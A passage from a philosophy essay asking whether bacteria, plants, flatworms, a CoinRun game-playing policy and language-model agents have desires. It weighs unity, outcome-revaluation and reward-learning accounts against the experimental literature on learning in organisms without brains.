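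*E. coli* has one kind of movement but several types of receptor, whose effects roughly add up at CheA. If a rise in aspartate lowers CheA's activity by 0.2 while a rise in a repellent raises it by 0.1, the cell swims as it would after a smaller rise in aspartate alone. The cues differ only in how far they move CheA's activity, so *E. coli* fits the second branch less well than its variety of receptors first suggests.

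A bacterium's receptors all control the same flagella, but this alone does not rule out wants, since a dog's eyes and nose also control the same legs. The stronger reason to deny that the bacterium has wants is that neither of two possible goals helps explain what unites its inputs. If the goal is food, it doesn't fit the behaviour, because the bacterium swims towards MeAsp, which it cannot use, and away from leucine, which it can. If the goal is a higher concentration of whatever binds its attractant receptors, it fits, but only because it repeats the mechanical description. Neither goal identifies a class of behaviour that the mechanical description leaves out.

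A defender of the bacterium could point to more than its swimming. When lactose is present and glucose is scarce, *E. coli* also makes enzymes that digest lactose, through a mechanism quite separate from the one for swimming, and both tend to feed it. But the kidneys and sweat glands both help to rid the body of excess water, and this hardly shows that the body wants its blood to be 90% water. Bennett can answer that behaviour must respond to evidence that it will achieve the goal. He can add that the requirement for more than one mechanism is a matter of degree, and that thousands of mechanisms support talk of wants far better than two. The first answer depends mostly on what counts as evidence, which counting mechanisms does not explain.

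A shoot that bends towards light is much like the chameleon. Creeping cinquefoil is a less clear case because it responds to its neighbours in three different ways. Plants detect neighbours largely through the amount and colour of the light that reaches them, so two or three parameters may govern all these responses.

The flatworm is an unclear case because biologists have yet to establish whether its tissue regenerates by one mechanism or more. If Durant and colleagues' model is right, the same competition between head-building and tail-building processes operates at every wound, which looks like one mechanism. But some worms grew barium-tolerant heads with a different pattern of gene activity, which suggests that there may be more than one.

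In CoinRun, every screen is different, and the agent runs, jumps and dodges. But random rightward moves collected the coin almost as often as the agent did, so a rule such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way" may cover most of the agent's behavior. That rule can be stated using only kinds of sensory input and movement.

Language-model agents do much better. A user can assign the goal of low emissions in a blunt order or a long policy document, which share a meaning, and the agent's purchases and sales share only their effect on the fund's emissions. Although the network performs the same arithmetic at every step, this isn't a single mechanism specific to goal-seeking, because the network performs that arithmetic when it writes a poem too, just as neurons fire in much the same way whatever an animal is doing. Arike and colleagues' finding that agents may partly repeat their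 earlier actions raises a more serious doubt. To the extent that an agent buys green shares because it bought them last time, a simpler rule does cover the behaviour.

### When the result loses its value

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food. It may also be pressing because past rewards have made this a habit in that cage, whether or not it still wants the food. Psychologists distinguish the two explanations by outcome revaluation, in which they change the value of the result and see whether the behaviour changes before the animal can learn anything new about the action.

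In a well-known experiment from 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then paired injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, with the lever food for some rats and the free food for others. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any food, the rats whose lever food had been paired with illness pressed less than the others.

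Two details of the design matter for bacteria and machines. No food came during the test, so the rats could not have been reacting to an unpleasant result of pressing. They had to combine what they had learned earlier about the lever with what they had learned later about the food. Both groups had been ill, so the difference had to come from a change specific to one food rather than a general loss of appetite or energy.

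Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended the use of such criteria, which they had proposed in 1990 as evidence that an animal acts on beliefs and desires. They did not claim that a single experiment could settle the matter. A rat that keeps pressing the lever might no longer want the food but have failed to connect it with the lever, so one can always save the hypothesis that the rat acts on beliefs and desires by changing another assumption. They said they had stressed the criteria's practical value rather than their logical force.

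The test may also be too strict a test of desire. A person may smoke from habit, or compulsively check a lock, after the result has lost its value, and arguably still want to do it. A thirsty newborn animal presumably wants to drink before it has learned what any action leads to. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against desire than passing it is for desire.

An animal's needs can change without changing what a result is worth to it. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, argue that hunger and thirst control goal-directed actions through two processes. In one, cues that the animal associates with food or water spur it on. In the other, which they call incentive learning, the animal learns what a food is worth in its present state by eating it. A rat trained to press a lever for food while hungry tends to keep pressing when tested after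 being fed until full, unless it has previously eaten that food when full.

Finding that a starved bacterium swims differently would not be enough to show desire. *E. coli* makes fewer flagella when it has plenty of glucose, but this changes its swimming in general, like a loss of energy in the rats. A closer parallel would use two attractants and devalue only one. Cells soaked in aspartate should ignore small further rises in aspartate while still responding to serine, which has a different receptor. But MeAsp, which binds the same receptor as aspartate and does not feed the cells, should have the same effect. This suggests that the soaked cells would be failing to detect the rises rather than losing interest in aspartate.

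Julius Adler's mutants come closer to a real test, because they swam towards galactose even though it was worthless to them as food. The response to oxygen depends on how the cell is using oxygen, but it is probably not an exception. A cell that could no longer use oxygen would presumably lose the signal along with the benefit, much as if experimenters had taken away a rat's sense of smell.

A root in nitrate takes up more of it when the plant's other roots are starved of nitrogen, so the plant's need changes its response to one nutrient. Even if researchers found that the response to phosphate stayed the same, the root would be reacting to nitrate already around it. To match the evidence from rats, they would have to let a root start growing towards a patch of nitrate, remove the nitrate, and supply the plant with nitrogen through its leaves. If the root then stopped growing towards the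 empty patch sooner than the root of a plant still short of nitrogen, that would be something like revaluation. But an ordinary effect of nitrogen on growth could produce the same result, so the experiment would also need a second nutrient for comparison.

It is hard to say what the equivalent of the rat experiment would be for a regenerating flatworm. The obvious way to make a head less valuable is to put the worm in barium, where normal heads die. The worms did grow heads that tolerated barium, but only after losing the old ones, and it took several weeks. They were adjusting to a bad result, which the rat experiment was designed to exclude.

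The CoinRun policy fails because, once training ends, its weights are fixed, it keeps no memory from one move to the next, and it no longer receives reward. An experimenter could make the right-hand side of the level worth nothing, or subtract points for going there, and the agent would still run to the right. Only more training could change this, and relearning the action is different from revaluing its result. An agent trained with an extra input showing which object was currently worth collecting could behave differently.

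Language-model agents also have frozen weights, but their context changes. Some changed their purchases at once when Menon and colleagues switched the assigned goal. This resembles outcome revaluation, except that the researchers replaced the goal itself. A closer copy of the rat experiment would give an agent one tool that earns red tokens and another that earns blue ones. The experimenter would then tell the agent that red tokens had become worthless, and neither tool would return any further results. An agent that dropped the red tool and kept using the blue one would pass.

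Capable models would probably pass the test easily, but this would show only that they pursue whatever the text makes valuable. If models' own rankings of outcomes expressed desires that controlled their work, the prizes in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions should have affected that work more than they did.

### A separate state for what is sought

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, contrasts two uses of a list. If a shopper is using it to decide what to buy and the bag doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the bag. If the list is an inventory of the bag, a mismatch means the list is wrong. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive, and suggests that some representations are both at once. She names these pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

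Beliefs are usually supposed to describe the world and desires to direct action, so one could require a system with desires to have separate states for each. Separate states can be combined freely. A creature with 5 possible goals and 20 situations it can recognise needs only 25 of them, but it would need up to 100 signals to cover every combination if each signal both described a situation and directed a response. Millikan thinks that a purely directive state is useless to an animal that cannot combine it with facts, so having one requires some capacity for practical inference.

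The distinction between desires and simpler states that both describe the world and direct action may not hold under teleosemantics, which explains content by biological function. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that, on this theory, all representations do both if simple ones do. If so, teleosemanticists cannot use the distinction to separate a bacterium from a person. They could still use a more practical test, which requires only that an experimenter can change what the system seeks without changing its information about the world, and vice versa.

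In *E. coli*, a high level of phosphate-carrying CheY signals both that conditions are getting worse and that the cell should tumble. The methyl groups on the receptors are closer to a pure record because they reflect an earlier concentration, but their only use is to adjust the tumbling rate. The resting level a₀ is a directive state of a kind, separate from any record of the surroundings, but it is not the goal of swimming.

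#### States that work through different behaviours

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, gives a stricter account of when a state represents what a system is to do. The state must be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours, and small changes in the state must produce small changes in the outcome. Activity in a monkey's premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movement, counts because it can produce a grasp with different fingers and from different starting positions. Ward classes a nerve cell that simply makes one muscle contract as a trigger instead. She argues that citing an outcome explains something only when the behaviour varies, because a state that always produces the same behaviour can be explained by its cause and effect alone.

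She also considers whether it is enough for one behaviour to serve several ends. A bacterium's flagella take it towards food and away from danger, but she points out that this could be true however simple its internal workings were. On her account, CheY is a trigger. The plant hormone auxin has many effects, but it takes part in nearly everything a plant does, and it seems to lack the specific link to one outcome that she requires.

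The flatworm is a better candidate for desire. Octanol left a change in normal-looking worms that affects the shape they regenerate, even after repeated cuts, without altering their present shape. But the change seems to affect only the odds of a second head, so it controls their shape loosely. Experimenters also have not found a separate record of the worm's current anatomy that the tissue compares with this change.

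#### Preferences without beliefs

Requiring separate states for beliefs and desires would rule out a creature with desires but no beliefs. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that such creatures are possible and that something like desire may have evolved first. He builds on Kim Sterelny's account of how belief-like states evolved. Sterelny begins with detection systems, in which a single cue triggers one response, as when a puff of air on a cockroach's hair cells makes it run. More demanding environments favour animals that combine several cues and can respond in several ways. Together, these abilities can lead to decoupled representations, which are lasting states that track the world without being tied to any one behaviour. On this account, *E. coli* combines cues but has too few responses to need a decoupled state.

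Spurrett asks how an animal would choose between possible responses. Most animals use the same limbs for many purposes, so a dog, for example, cannot walk and scratch at the same time. It also has to weigh food against water, rest and safety. A preference, in his minimal sense, is a state that ranks the available actions according to the conditions the animal detects. Such a ranking could make the animal's choices efficient even if the animal stored no picture of the world. His evidence that this can work is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward which action to take in each situation, without learning how one situation leads to another.

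Some programs of this kind receive much of their information ready-made. A chess program, for example, does not have to work out from an image which piece is a bishop. Spurrett thinks the argument therefore needs care, and he supports it with research on eye movements. An eye can look at only one target at a time, and activity in the neural maps that select the target rises with the target's learned value. He also considers the objection that detecting a condition already amounts to a belief, and answers that a state which disappears with its cue is too slight to be one. This seems right, since otherwise a cockroach would have beliefs about the air just because its hair cells respond to it.

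CoinRun fits Spurrett's argument in one respect, because its networks had to learn from raw pixels. The policy also ranks moves by making some more probable than others. But he allows that fixed reflexes or lookup tables could select an action without any preferences, and the trained policy resembles a very large lookup table. The critic plays no part in choosing moves. Whether the policy has preferences therefore depends on whether a ranking that value shaped during training still counts as a ranking by value. In either case, the policy has no separate state for the right-hand side.

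A plant faces the kind of problem that Spurrett says preferences solve, since sugar that goes to the roots is not available to the leaves. But simple competition between the organs might divide the sugar, so facing the problem doesn't show that a plant ranks its options. Animals also solve some such problems without a ranking. A giant sea slug will eat other slugs' eggs but spares its own while it is laying, because a hormone stops its mouth from moving.

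Language-model agents seem to have the clearest separation between a goal and information about the current state. In a trading agent, the system prompt holds the assigned goal and the record of trades holds the state of the portfolio, and an experimenter can edit either without changing the other. But the assigned goal is no more a desire than a shopping list is. A shopping list directs a shopper who already has some reason to follow it, and an assigned goal likewise depends on the model's general tendency to follow instructions. Nobody has shown that this tendency is a separate state.

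Researchers could look for a desire inside the network, as Arghal and colleagues looked for the position of a goal. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out a general method of listing the roles that beliefs, desires and intentions each play, then checking whether an internal state fits exactly one list. It then argues that in standard cases present tools cannot support such conclusions, because it is doubtful how far their findings reflect the model's ordinary operation.

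### Agents without desires

Fulda (2013) argues in *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency* that the search for desires in bacteria rests on the mistaken assumption that goal-directed behaviour must come from representations of goals and means. Anyone who accepts this assumption must treat a bacterium as either a mere mechanism or a small thinker. He counts a bacterium as an agent because it reliably responds to its surroundings as opportunities for reaching its goals. Such agency comes in degrees, with no strict boundary. All natural agents have biological goals, but only cognitive agents can also pursue goals that are not biological. Bacteria cannot, so he considers them agents but not cognitive agents.

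This fits the results for *E. coli* well. It also explains why one can readily call the bacterium goal-directed but hesitate to say that it wants anything. The criterion is harder to apply to machines. A CoinRun policy has a non-biological goal, but only because it has no biological goals to set aside, which can hardly make it more cognitive than a bacterium. Fulda's idea is presumably that a cognitive agent can take up goals of many kinds, as a person can fast for a cause. Language-model agents do take up many kinds of goals, though at the prompting of users. Fulda's account is about living agents that have to survive and reproduce, so it doesn't directly settle whether language-model agents are cognitive.

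### Wants as whatever explains behaviour

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Interpretationists reject the search for a special inner state. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known advocate, calls explaining a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it the intentional stance, and is willing to take this stance even towards a thermostat. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the view requires neither consciousness nor intelligence and allows that very simple creatures could have desires.

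The answer then depends on what counts as a good explanation of behaviour. Bennett shows that a loose standard is worthless because it lets us pair almost any desire with a belief that fits the behaviour. If an animal climbs a tree, we can say that it wanted warmth and thought there was a fire at the top, or that it wanted food and thought the treetop was edible. To rule out such explanations, he requires that an animal's beliefs depend systematically on what its senses detect, and that its desires stay fairly constant or change for observable reasons, such as having just eaten its fill.

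Even with these limits, the bacterium's behaviour fits two accounts. It may want food and believe that MeAsp is food, or it may want MeAsp itself, and both accounts predict the same swimming. An interpretationist can accept that there is no fact about which is right. But a description of the mechanism also predicts the swimming, and in more detail, so it is doubtful that either account explains the behaviour well. Interpretationists could attribute wants only where doing so reveals a pattern that the mechanistic description misses, but this in effect adopts the unity condition. Without that requirement, they will have trouble denying that a thermostat has wants.

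The same standard supports attributing wants to language-model agents, at least for now. Knowing that an agent is supposed to minimise emissions helps to predict its trades, and nobody yet has a more illuminating way to predict them from the weights. Part of this support may come from ignorance, which Bennett considers a poor reason for talking about wants. If researchers found a simple rule behind the trades, that would show the agent never had the wants. Such a rule is unlikely for the best agents, because they can follow so many kinds of instructions.

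A language model's goals can change with its prompt and still count as desires, because an edited instruction is an observable cause of the change, just as a heavy meal is an observable cause of lost hunger. It is less clear whether the model's dispositions are otherwise stable. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main philosophical conditions for having internal representations, but find the evidence that they have stable dispositions to act inconclusive. Later experiments on preferences and goal drift have improved that evidence without removing the doubt. The most consistent desire to attribute to such a model is still a fairly thin one, to do what its context calls for within limits set by training.

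### The cases compared

The table includes the lever-pressing rat for comparison. A question mark means the evidence is incomplete or it is unclear how the test applies. Reward theories, which tie desire to learning from reward, are a separate matter.

| Case | Unity condition | Outcome revaluation | Separate state for what is sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat pressing a lever | Yes | Yes, unless pressing has become a habit | Yes (?) |
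| *E. coli* in a gradient | No | No | No |
| Foraging plant | No for simple bending; cinquefoil (?) | No (?) | No (?) |
| Regenerating flatworm | (?) | (?) | Partly (?) |
| CoinRun policy | No (?) | No | No |
| Language-model agent, for an assigned goal | Yes (?) | Yes for some models (?) | Yes, if the prompt counts as part of the agent (?) |

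## Whether desire requires learning from reward

The unity condition, outcome revaluation and the search for separate states all concern how a system works now. Some philosophers think its past matters too, and that a system acts for the sake of something, or wants it, only if it has learned to behave as it does. Most of them require that it learned from reward. This requirement could distinguish *E. coli* from the CoinRun policy, although neither did well on the other tests. A reward signal shaped the policy during training, whereas each bacterium starts life already able to climb gradients.

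### Learning what a state indicates

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his account as three conditions. An output of type B is an action if:

1. internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state;
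3. it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird comes across red pellets while exploring, and its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at one, finds it tasty, and after a while pecks whenever its visual system is in that state. The link between the state and the pecking formed because the state occurs when pellets are present. If the state had occurred just as often with pebbles, pecking would have been rewarded less often and the link might never have formed. For Dretske, the state has become a thought that red pellets are there, and what the thought is about helps to explain why the bird pecks.

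Dretske contrasted such animals with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, so it meets the first condition. But no gilia learned to change colour then. A thermostat also fails, because its manufacturer installed the link between temperature and heating. *E. coli* fails too. A drop in CheA's activity goes with a rise in attractant and makes the cell tumble less, but the cell did not acquire this link during its life.

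Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or design could establish the link, so it is unclear why learning must do so. For example, gilias that tracked the season accurately presumably left more descendants, so the correlation between colour and season helps to explain why today's plants change colour when they do. Butlin thinks it unsatisfying to reply only that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. He suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its initial form, but admits that a full defence would need more argument.

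Dretske's supporters could add that selection changes which plants exist, while learning changes a particular animal. The bird pecks because of what happened to it, but nothing in a gilia's own life set up its response to the season. This difference is real, but it does not show that only the bird has thoughts. Requiring learning for desire is also awkward because, like requiring outcome revaluation, it excludes the thirsty newborn.

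### An image classifier that pursues nothing

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, AlexNet assigned a probability to each category, and an algorithm compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the weights. Some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas and to cause the answer "panda", and training preserved the weights responsible because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it only labels one image after another and doesn't pursue anything.

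According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because of what they contribute to later success. Its labels have no effect on which image comes next, and its training corrected each label separately. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system receives a numerical reward after each output, and the output also helps to determine the next situation. Butlin therefore counts something as an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning, and the process behind this is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about which outputs lead to which new situations, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

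DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, meets this standard. It uses a method called Q-learning, in which the program estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it moves its estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action there according to the current estimates, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

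Suppose that an agent starts in a hallway. Going left earns 2 and ends the episode. Going right earns nothing but leads to a room with a box, and opening the box earns 10 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let each update move an estimate by half the error. If the agent goes right and opens the box three times, the errors and estimates are:

| Trip | Error for going right | New estimate for going right | Error for opening the box | New estimate for opening the box |
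|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first trip, the agent finds that opening the box is worth more than it had estimated, but it has already made its update for going right. On the second trip, the error for going right is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for going left can never exceed 2, so from then on the agent values going right more, although that step has never earned a reward itself. With more trips, the estimates approach 9 for going right and 10 for opening the box.

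Butlin also counts programs that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to look ahead, and programs that average the total reward that has followed each action. He excludes a program that plans with a model its programmers supplied, since it has learned nothing. He also generally excludes programs that only learn which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices don't change the situation they face next.

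On this account, whether something is an agent depends on its history as well as its present dispositions. Engineers could record how a trained agent moves in every situation and train a second network to copy it by supervised learning, the method behind AlexNet. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training never used the consequences of the moves. This difference doesn't matter for goal-directedness in the broad sense, because the copy would get back on course as reliably as the original.

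### Desire as a role in learning

Dretske's and Butlin's accounts concern agency, but Dretske also thought that an animal's desires determine which states will reward it. Timothy Schroeder developed this idea into a full theory of desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, an organism desires *p* if it uses representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning. For example, when a thirsty woman registers that she has tea, her brain's reward system may produce a signal that strengthens whatever she did to get it. On Schroeder's theory, the tea's role in producing that signal makes it something she desires. Her trips to the kettle, her pleasure and her recurring thoughts of tea are only common effects of the desire.

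Schroeder bases the theory on neuroscience. He argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing system is the common cause of the actions, the pleasure and some of the thoughts we associate with desire, and that its output is a form of unconscious learning. A strange consequence of the theory is that a creature that by nature could neither move nor feel might still have desires, if it could represent things and learn in the right way.

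The reward-based theory also handles a case that is a problem for the action-based theory. Warren Quinn imagined a man, "Radioman", who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, although he gets no pleasure from it and sees no reason to do it. Radioman wants radios to be on if desires are dispositions to act, but he need not want this if desires are sources of reward. The trained CoinRun policy, which goes right whatever is there, is much like Radioman.

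Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, agrees that desires are states of the reward system but disagrees with Schroeder and his co-author Nomy Arpaly about which states they are. The system continuously calculates how much reward the animal is receiving and how much to expect next, and it learns from the difference between expected and received reward. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states involved in calculating received reward. Pober instead holds that to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding. In the formula for the temporal-difference error, the original theory roughly ties desire to *R*, and the revised theory ties it to the estimates *Q*.

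Pober gives two examples to show why this matters. Homer remembers loving a certain chocolate bar as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge finds the idea of frogs' legs disgusting, but she tries them to please her host and loves them. The original theory implies that Homer did not want the chocolate and that Marge had wanted frogs' legs all along. Its defenders can say that Homer wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it, but the revised theory gives the more natural answer directly.

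Pober's main argument concerns timing. In an experiment that Schultz and colleagues published in 1992, monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light blinked. Early on, their dopamine cells responded when the juice arrived. After training, they responded to the light instead. Since a desire has to move an animal to act before it gets what it wants, Pober concludes that only expected reward comes early enough to be the desire.

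Arpaly and Schroeder deny that reward predictions are part of desires, because desires, unlike predictions, cannot be true or false. Pober replies that they are mistaken about what desires must be like. Anyone who accepts Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, will find Arpaly and Schroeder's objection weak. The dispute also affects how much we blame addicts, whose reward systems consistently predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. For Arpaly and Schroeder, these faulty predictions are separate from the addict's desires, so they can reduce the addict's responsibility. On the revised theory, the predictions are part of the desires.

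### What organisms without brains can learn

If these theories are right, whether a plant or a single cell wants anything depends partly on what kinds of learning it is capable of. In habituation, an organism stops responding to a stimulus that keeps recurring. In Pavlovian conditioning, it comes to respond to a cue that predicts something important. In instrumental learning, it changes what it does because of the results of its actions. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, calls instrumental learning the more advanced type of associative learning.

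Habituation is the best established of these forms of learning in organisms without brains. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment in which it had to cross a bridge containing quinine, which repels it, to reach food. Over five days its aversion to quinine faded, but it still avoided caffeine, so the change was not simply fatigue. With salt, one study found habituation and another found growing avoidance.

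*Stentor* also habituates, contracting less and less often when researchers keep tapping it. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that it does this with molecular machinery like that in human neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein synthesis sped up habituation, contrary to their effects in animals.

Habituation does not require information about results. Suppose a cell contracts at the first tap with probability 0.9, and each tap multiplies this probability by 0.8. After five taps, the probability is about 0.29. This rule has no term for whether the taps did harm, whereas the temporal-difference error depends on the reward *R*. Habituation is often useful, but it is not learning from reward. *Engineering Basal Cognition* proposes minimal genetic circuits that would produce habituation.

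#### Peas that followed a fan

The best-known claim of conditioning in plants comes from *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016). The researchers grew peas in the dark inside Y-shaped tubes, so that each plant had to grow into one arm or the other. For three days, a fan came on an hour before a light, either in the same arm as the light or in the opposite one. On the fourth day, they left the lights off and placed the fan so that, according to the training, light should appear in the arm that had not been lit last. About two thirds of the trained plants grew into that arm. Plants without a fan that day always grew towards where the light had last shone.

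Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with larger groups, scored by an observer who did not know the plants' treatment. The main comparisons used 40 to 61 plants per group, up from 9 to 13 in the original. The fan made no significant difference. However, plants without a fan had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, so Markel did not reproduce the baseline that the original experiment relied on. This makes any effect of the fan harder to detect, so the result is weaker evidence against learning than the sample sizes suggest. Markel also had to exclude about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

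Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing this kind of learning. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, answered that the differences between the set-ups could not explain the failure. One difference was that Markel used another variety of pea because the original was unavailable. Small changes can matter, as when critics dismissed Jennings's observations of *Stentor* after a failed replication that used a different species, and later work with the right species supported him. Still, a claim this surprising needs independent replication. Positive results from the 1960s were never independently replicated either, according to the review of plant learning that *Debunking a myth* cites.

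Even a successful replication would not show that the pea learned from the results of its own behaviour. The light came on at set times whatever the pea did, so the pea could at most have learned to associate the fan with the light. That might satisfy Dretske's conditions, and the revised reward theory might apply if the light worked as a reward, but it would give no reason to think that the pea meets Butlin's condition.

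#### Paramecium and the wire

In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that feeds on bacteria. Every third time, she coated the wire with bacteria. After this training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, while cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such change. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) revived her work, which they consider a convincing demonstration of Pavlovian conditioning.

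Her critics suspected that the cells were gathering around bacteria left in the water near the wire. Two of them, Katz and Deterline, repeated her result and found that it disappeared after they stirred the dish vigorously. Gershman and colleagues reply that stirring also spreads the food around, so the wire no longer predicts it, and animals stop responding to a cue in those conditions. Since the stirring result fits both explanations, "convincing" seems too strong. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* likewise finds many studies of learning in such cells hard to interpret because they lack controls. Experimenters could separate the explanations by moving trained cells into clean fluid in a new dish before the test, which would leave behind the bacteria but not any memory stored in the cells.

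Other results are similarly mixed. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes single cells that learned to avoid a tone paired with an electric shock and remembered it for at least a day, but adds that similar attempts with shock or heat failed. Reviewers disagree about the controls in what seems to be the same experiment. Gershman and colleagues say the cells did not learn when the researchers paired tone and shock at random, while *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says the experiment did not rule out a general increase in sensitivity. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) reported conditioning in another kind of cell in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*. Gershman told Refractor that a newer study of *Stentor* suggests individual cells can carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms".

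Old conditioning results can be hard to reproduce even in animals with brains. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports that neither historical nor modern methods worked on two species of planarian.

#### Learning from results

The experiments that come closest to showing instrumental learning in single cells involve escape. *Paramecium* cells in a narrow tube get faster at swimming down and out over repeated trials, as if they were learning that this action brings relief. But Hinkle and Wood found in 1994 that *Stentor* swam down more often even when the way out was at the top, which is not what we would expect if the cells were learning from successful escapes.

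The slime mould is a better candidate for learning from reward. Researchers placed it between two arms of a dish that differed in how often and how much food it would find. It extended into both and eventually concentrated on one. Its probability of exploring an arm was roughly proportional to the number of food sites it had already met there, so past results changed what it did. The mechanism may be local, however. The cell's tubes thicken near food and carry more material that way, so the cell would grow faster in the arm with more food without comparing the two.

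This set-up is known as a two-armed bandit, after slot machines, and success at such tasks is not generally enough for agency on Butlin's account. One point in the slime mould's favour is that, unlike a gambler at a slot machine, it changes what it meets next when it extends along an arm. But the rule that best fitted its behaviour did not include this effect. The slime mould would come much closer to what Butlin requires if there were evidence that it gave up a nearby food site to reach a richer one accessible only by a detour, and did so more often with experience.

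### Who uses the reward

AI systems learn from reward, but some do so only in the sense that something outside them uses the reward to change them. In the game CoinRun, a training algorithm used the reward for reaching the coin to adjust the policy's weights, but the policy never received the reward as an input. A rat, by contrast, contains the machinery that turns food into a learning signal.

One response is to count the policy and the training algorithm as a single system. That system learns from a signal that the agent has reached the coin, so if the signal counts as a representation, the system is a candidate for desiring the coin on Schroeder's theory. But the policy it produced ran past the coin. We would have to say that the training system wanted the coin and produced a policy that pursued something else, which is coherent but attributes no desire to the policy itself.

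The revised reward theory fits CoinRun even less well. Pober identifies desire with expected reward because the expectation moves the animal to act. In CoinRun, the critic estimated future reward, but its estimates play no part in choosing moves. DQN is a better candidate because it chooses its moves by comparing its estimates of future reward. On this theory, two game-playing programs could therefore behave in much the same way but differ in whether they have desires, depending on whether their engineers designed them to use such estimates to choose moves.

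### Frozen weights

Engineers usually stop adjusting a network's weights at some point before using it. Butlin holds that if the network was an agent before then, it still is. On his view, an output is an action if the right kind of process caused it, and stopping learning does not change what caused the network's present policy. A system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning explains more of what it does. He also considers the alternative that agents are things with the capacity to learn in the right way, which would make a network an agent before its first update but no longer one once engineers froze its weights.

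Schroeder's theory is closer to the alternative. In his account, to have a standing desire for something is to be organised so that representing it would contribute to a learning signal. A frozen network produces no learning signal, so nothing it represents can contribute to one. A frozen DQN would meet only half of Pober's definition. It would keep its estimates of future reward, but the state would not be ready to produce a learning signal, which his theory also requires.

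If a woman took a drug that blocked reward-based learning for a day, but still asked for tea, went to some trouble to get it and enjoyed it, most people would say that she wanted it. Schroeder could answer that the drug only masks a capacity she still has, just as people keep their desires under anaesthetic. It is unclear whether freezing a network's weights masks a capacity to learn in the same way. Engineers can resume training whenever they like, but the training program is not part of the network, so the answer again depends on whether we count that program as part of the system.

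### Learning within a prompt

Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can change this. He mentions InstructGPT, which developers fine-tuned using people's judgments of its responses to prompts. If each word counts as an output, it changes the input for the next word, and the reward depends on the whole sequence, so the training seems to meet his condition. If a whole response counts as one output, the process looks more like choosing among slot machines, where one choice doesn't affect later inputs. Training a model on tasks in which it uses tools over many steps would meet the condition more clearly, because an early step may be worth taking only for the later steps it makes possible.

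A model with frozen weights can also change its behaviour in response to experience within a single prompt. Suppose an agent can call two tools and receives a number after each call. The numbers average 3 for one tool and 7 for the other, and after several calls to each, the agent uses only the second. But if its instructions had described the numbers as penalties, a capable model would probably have chosen the first. The instructions determine which results count as good, and the agent may just be inferring from the record what to do.

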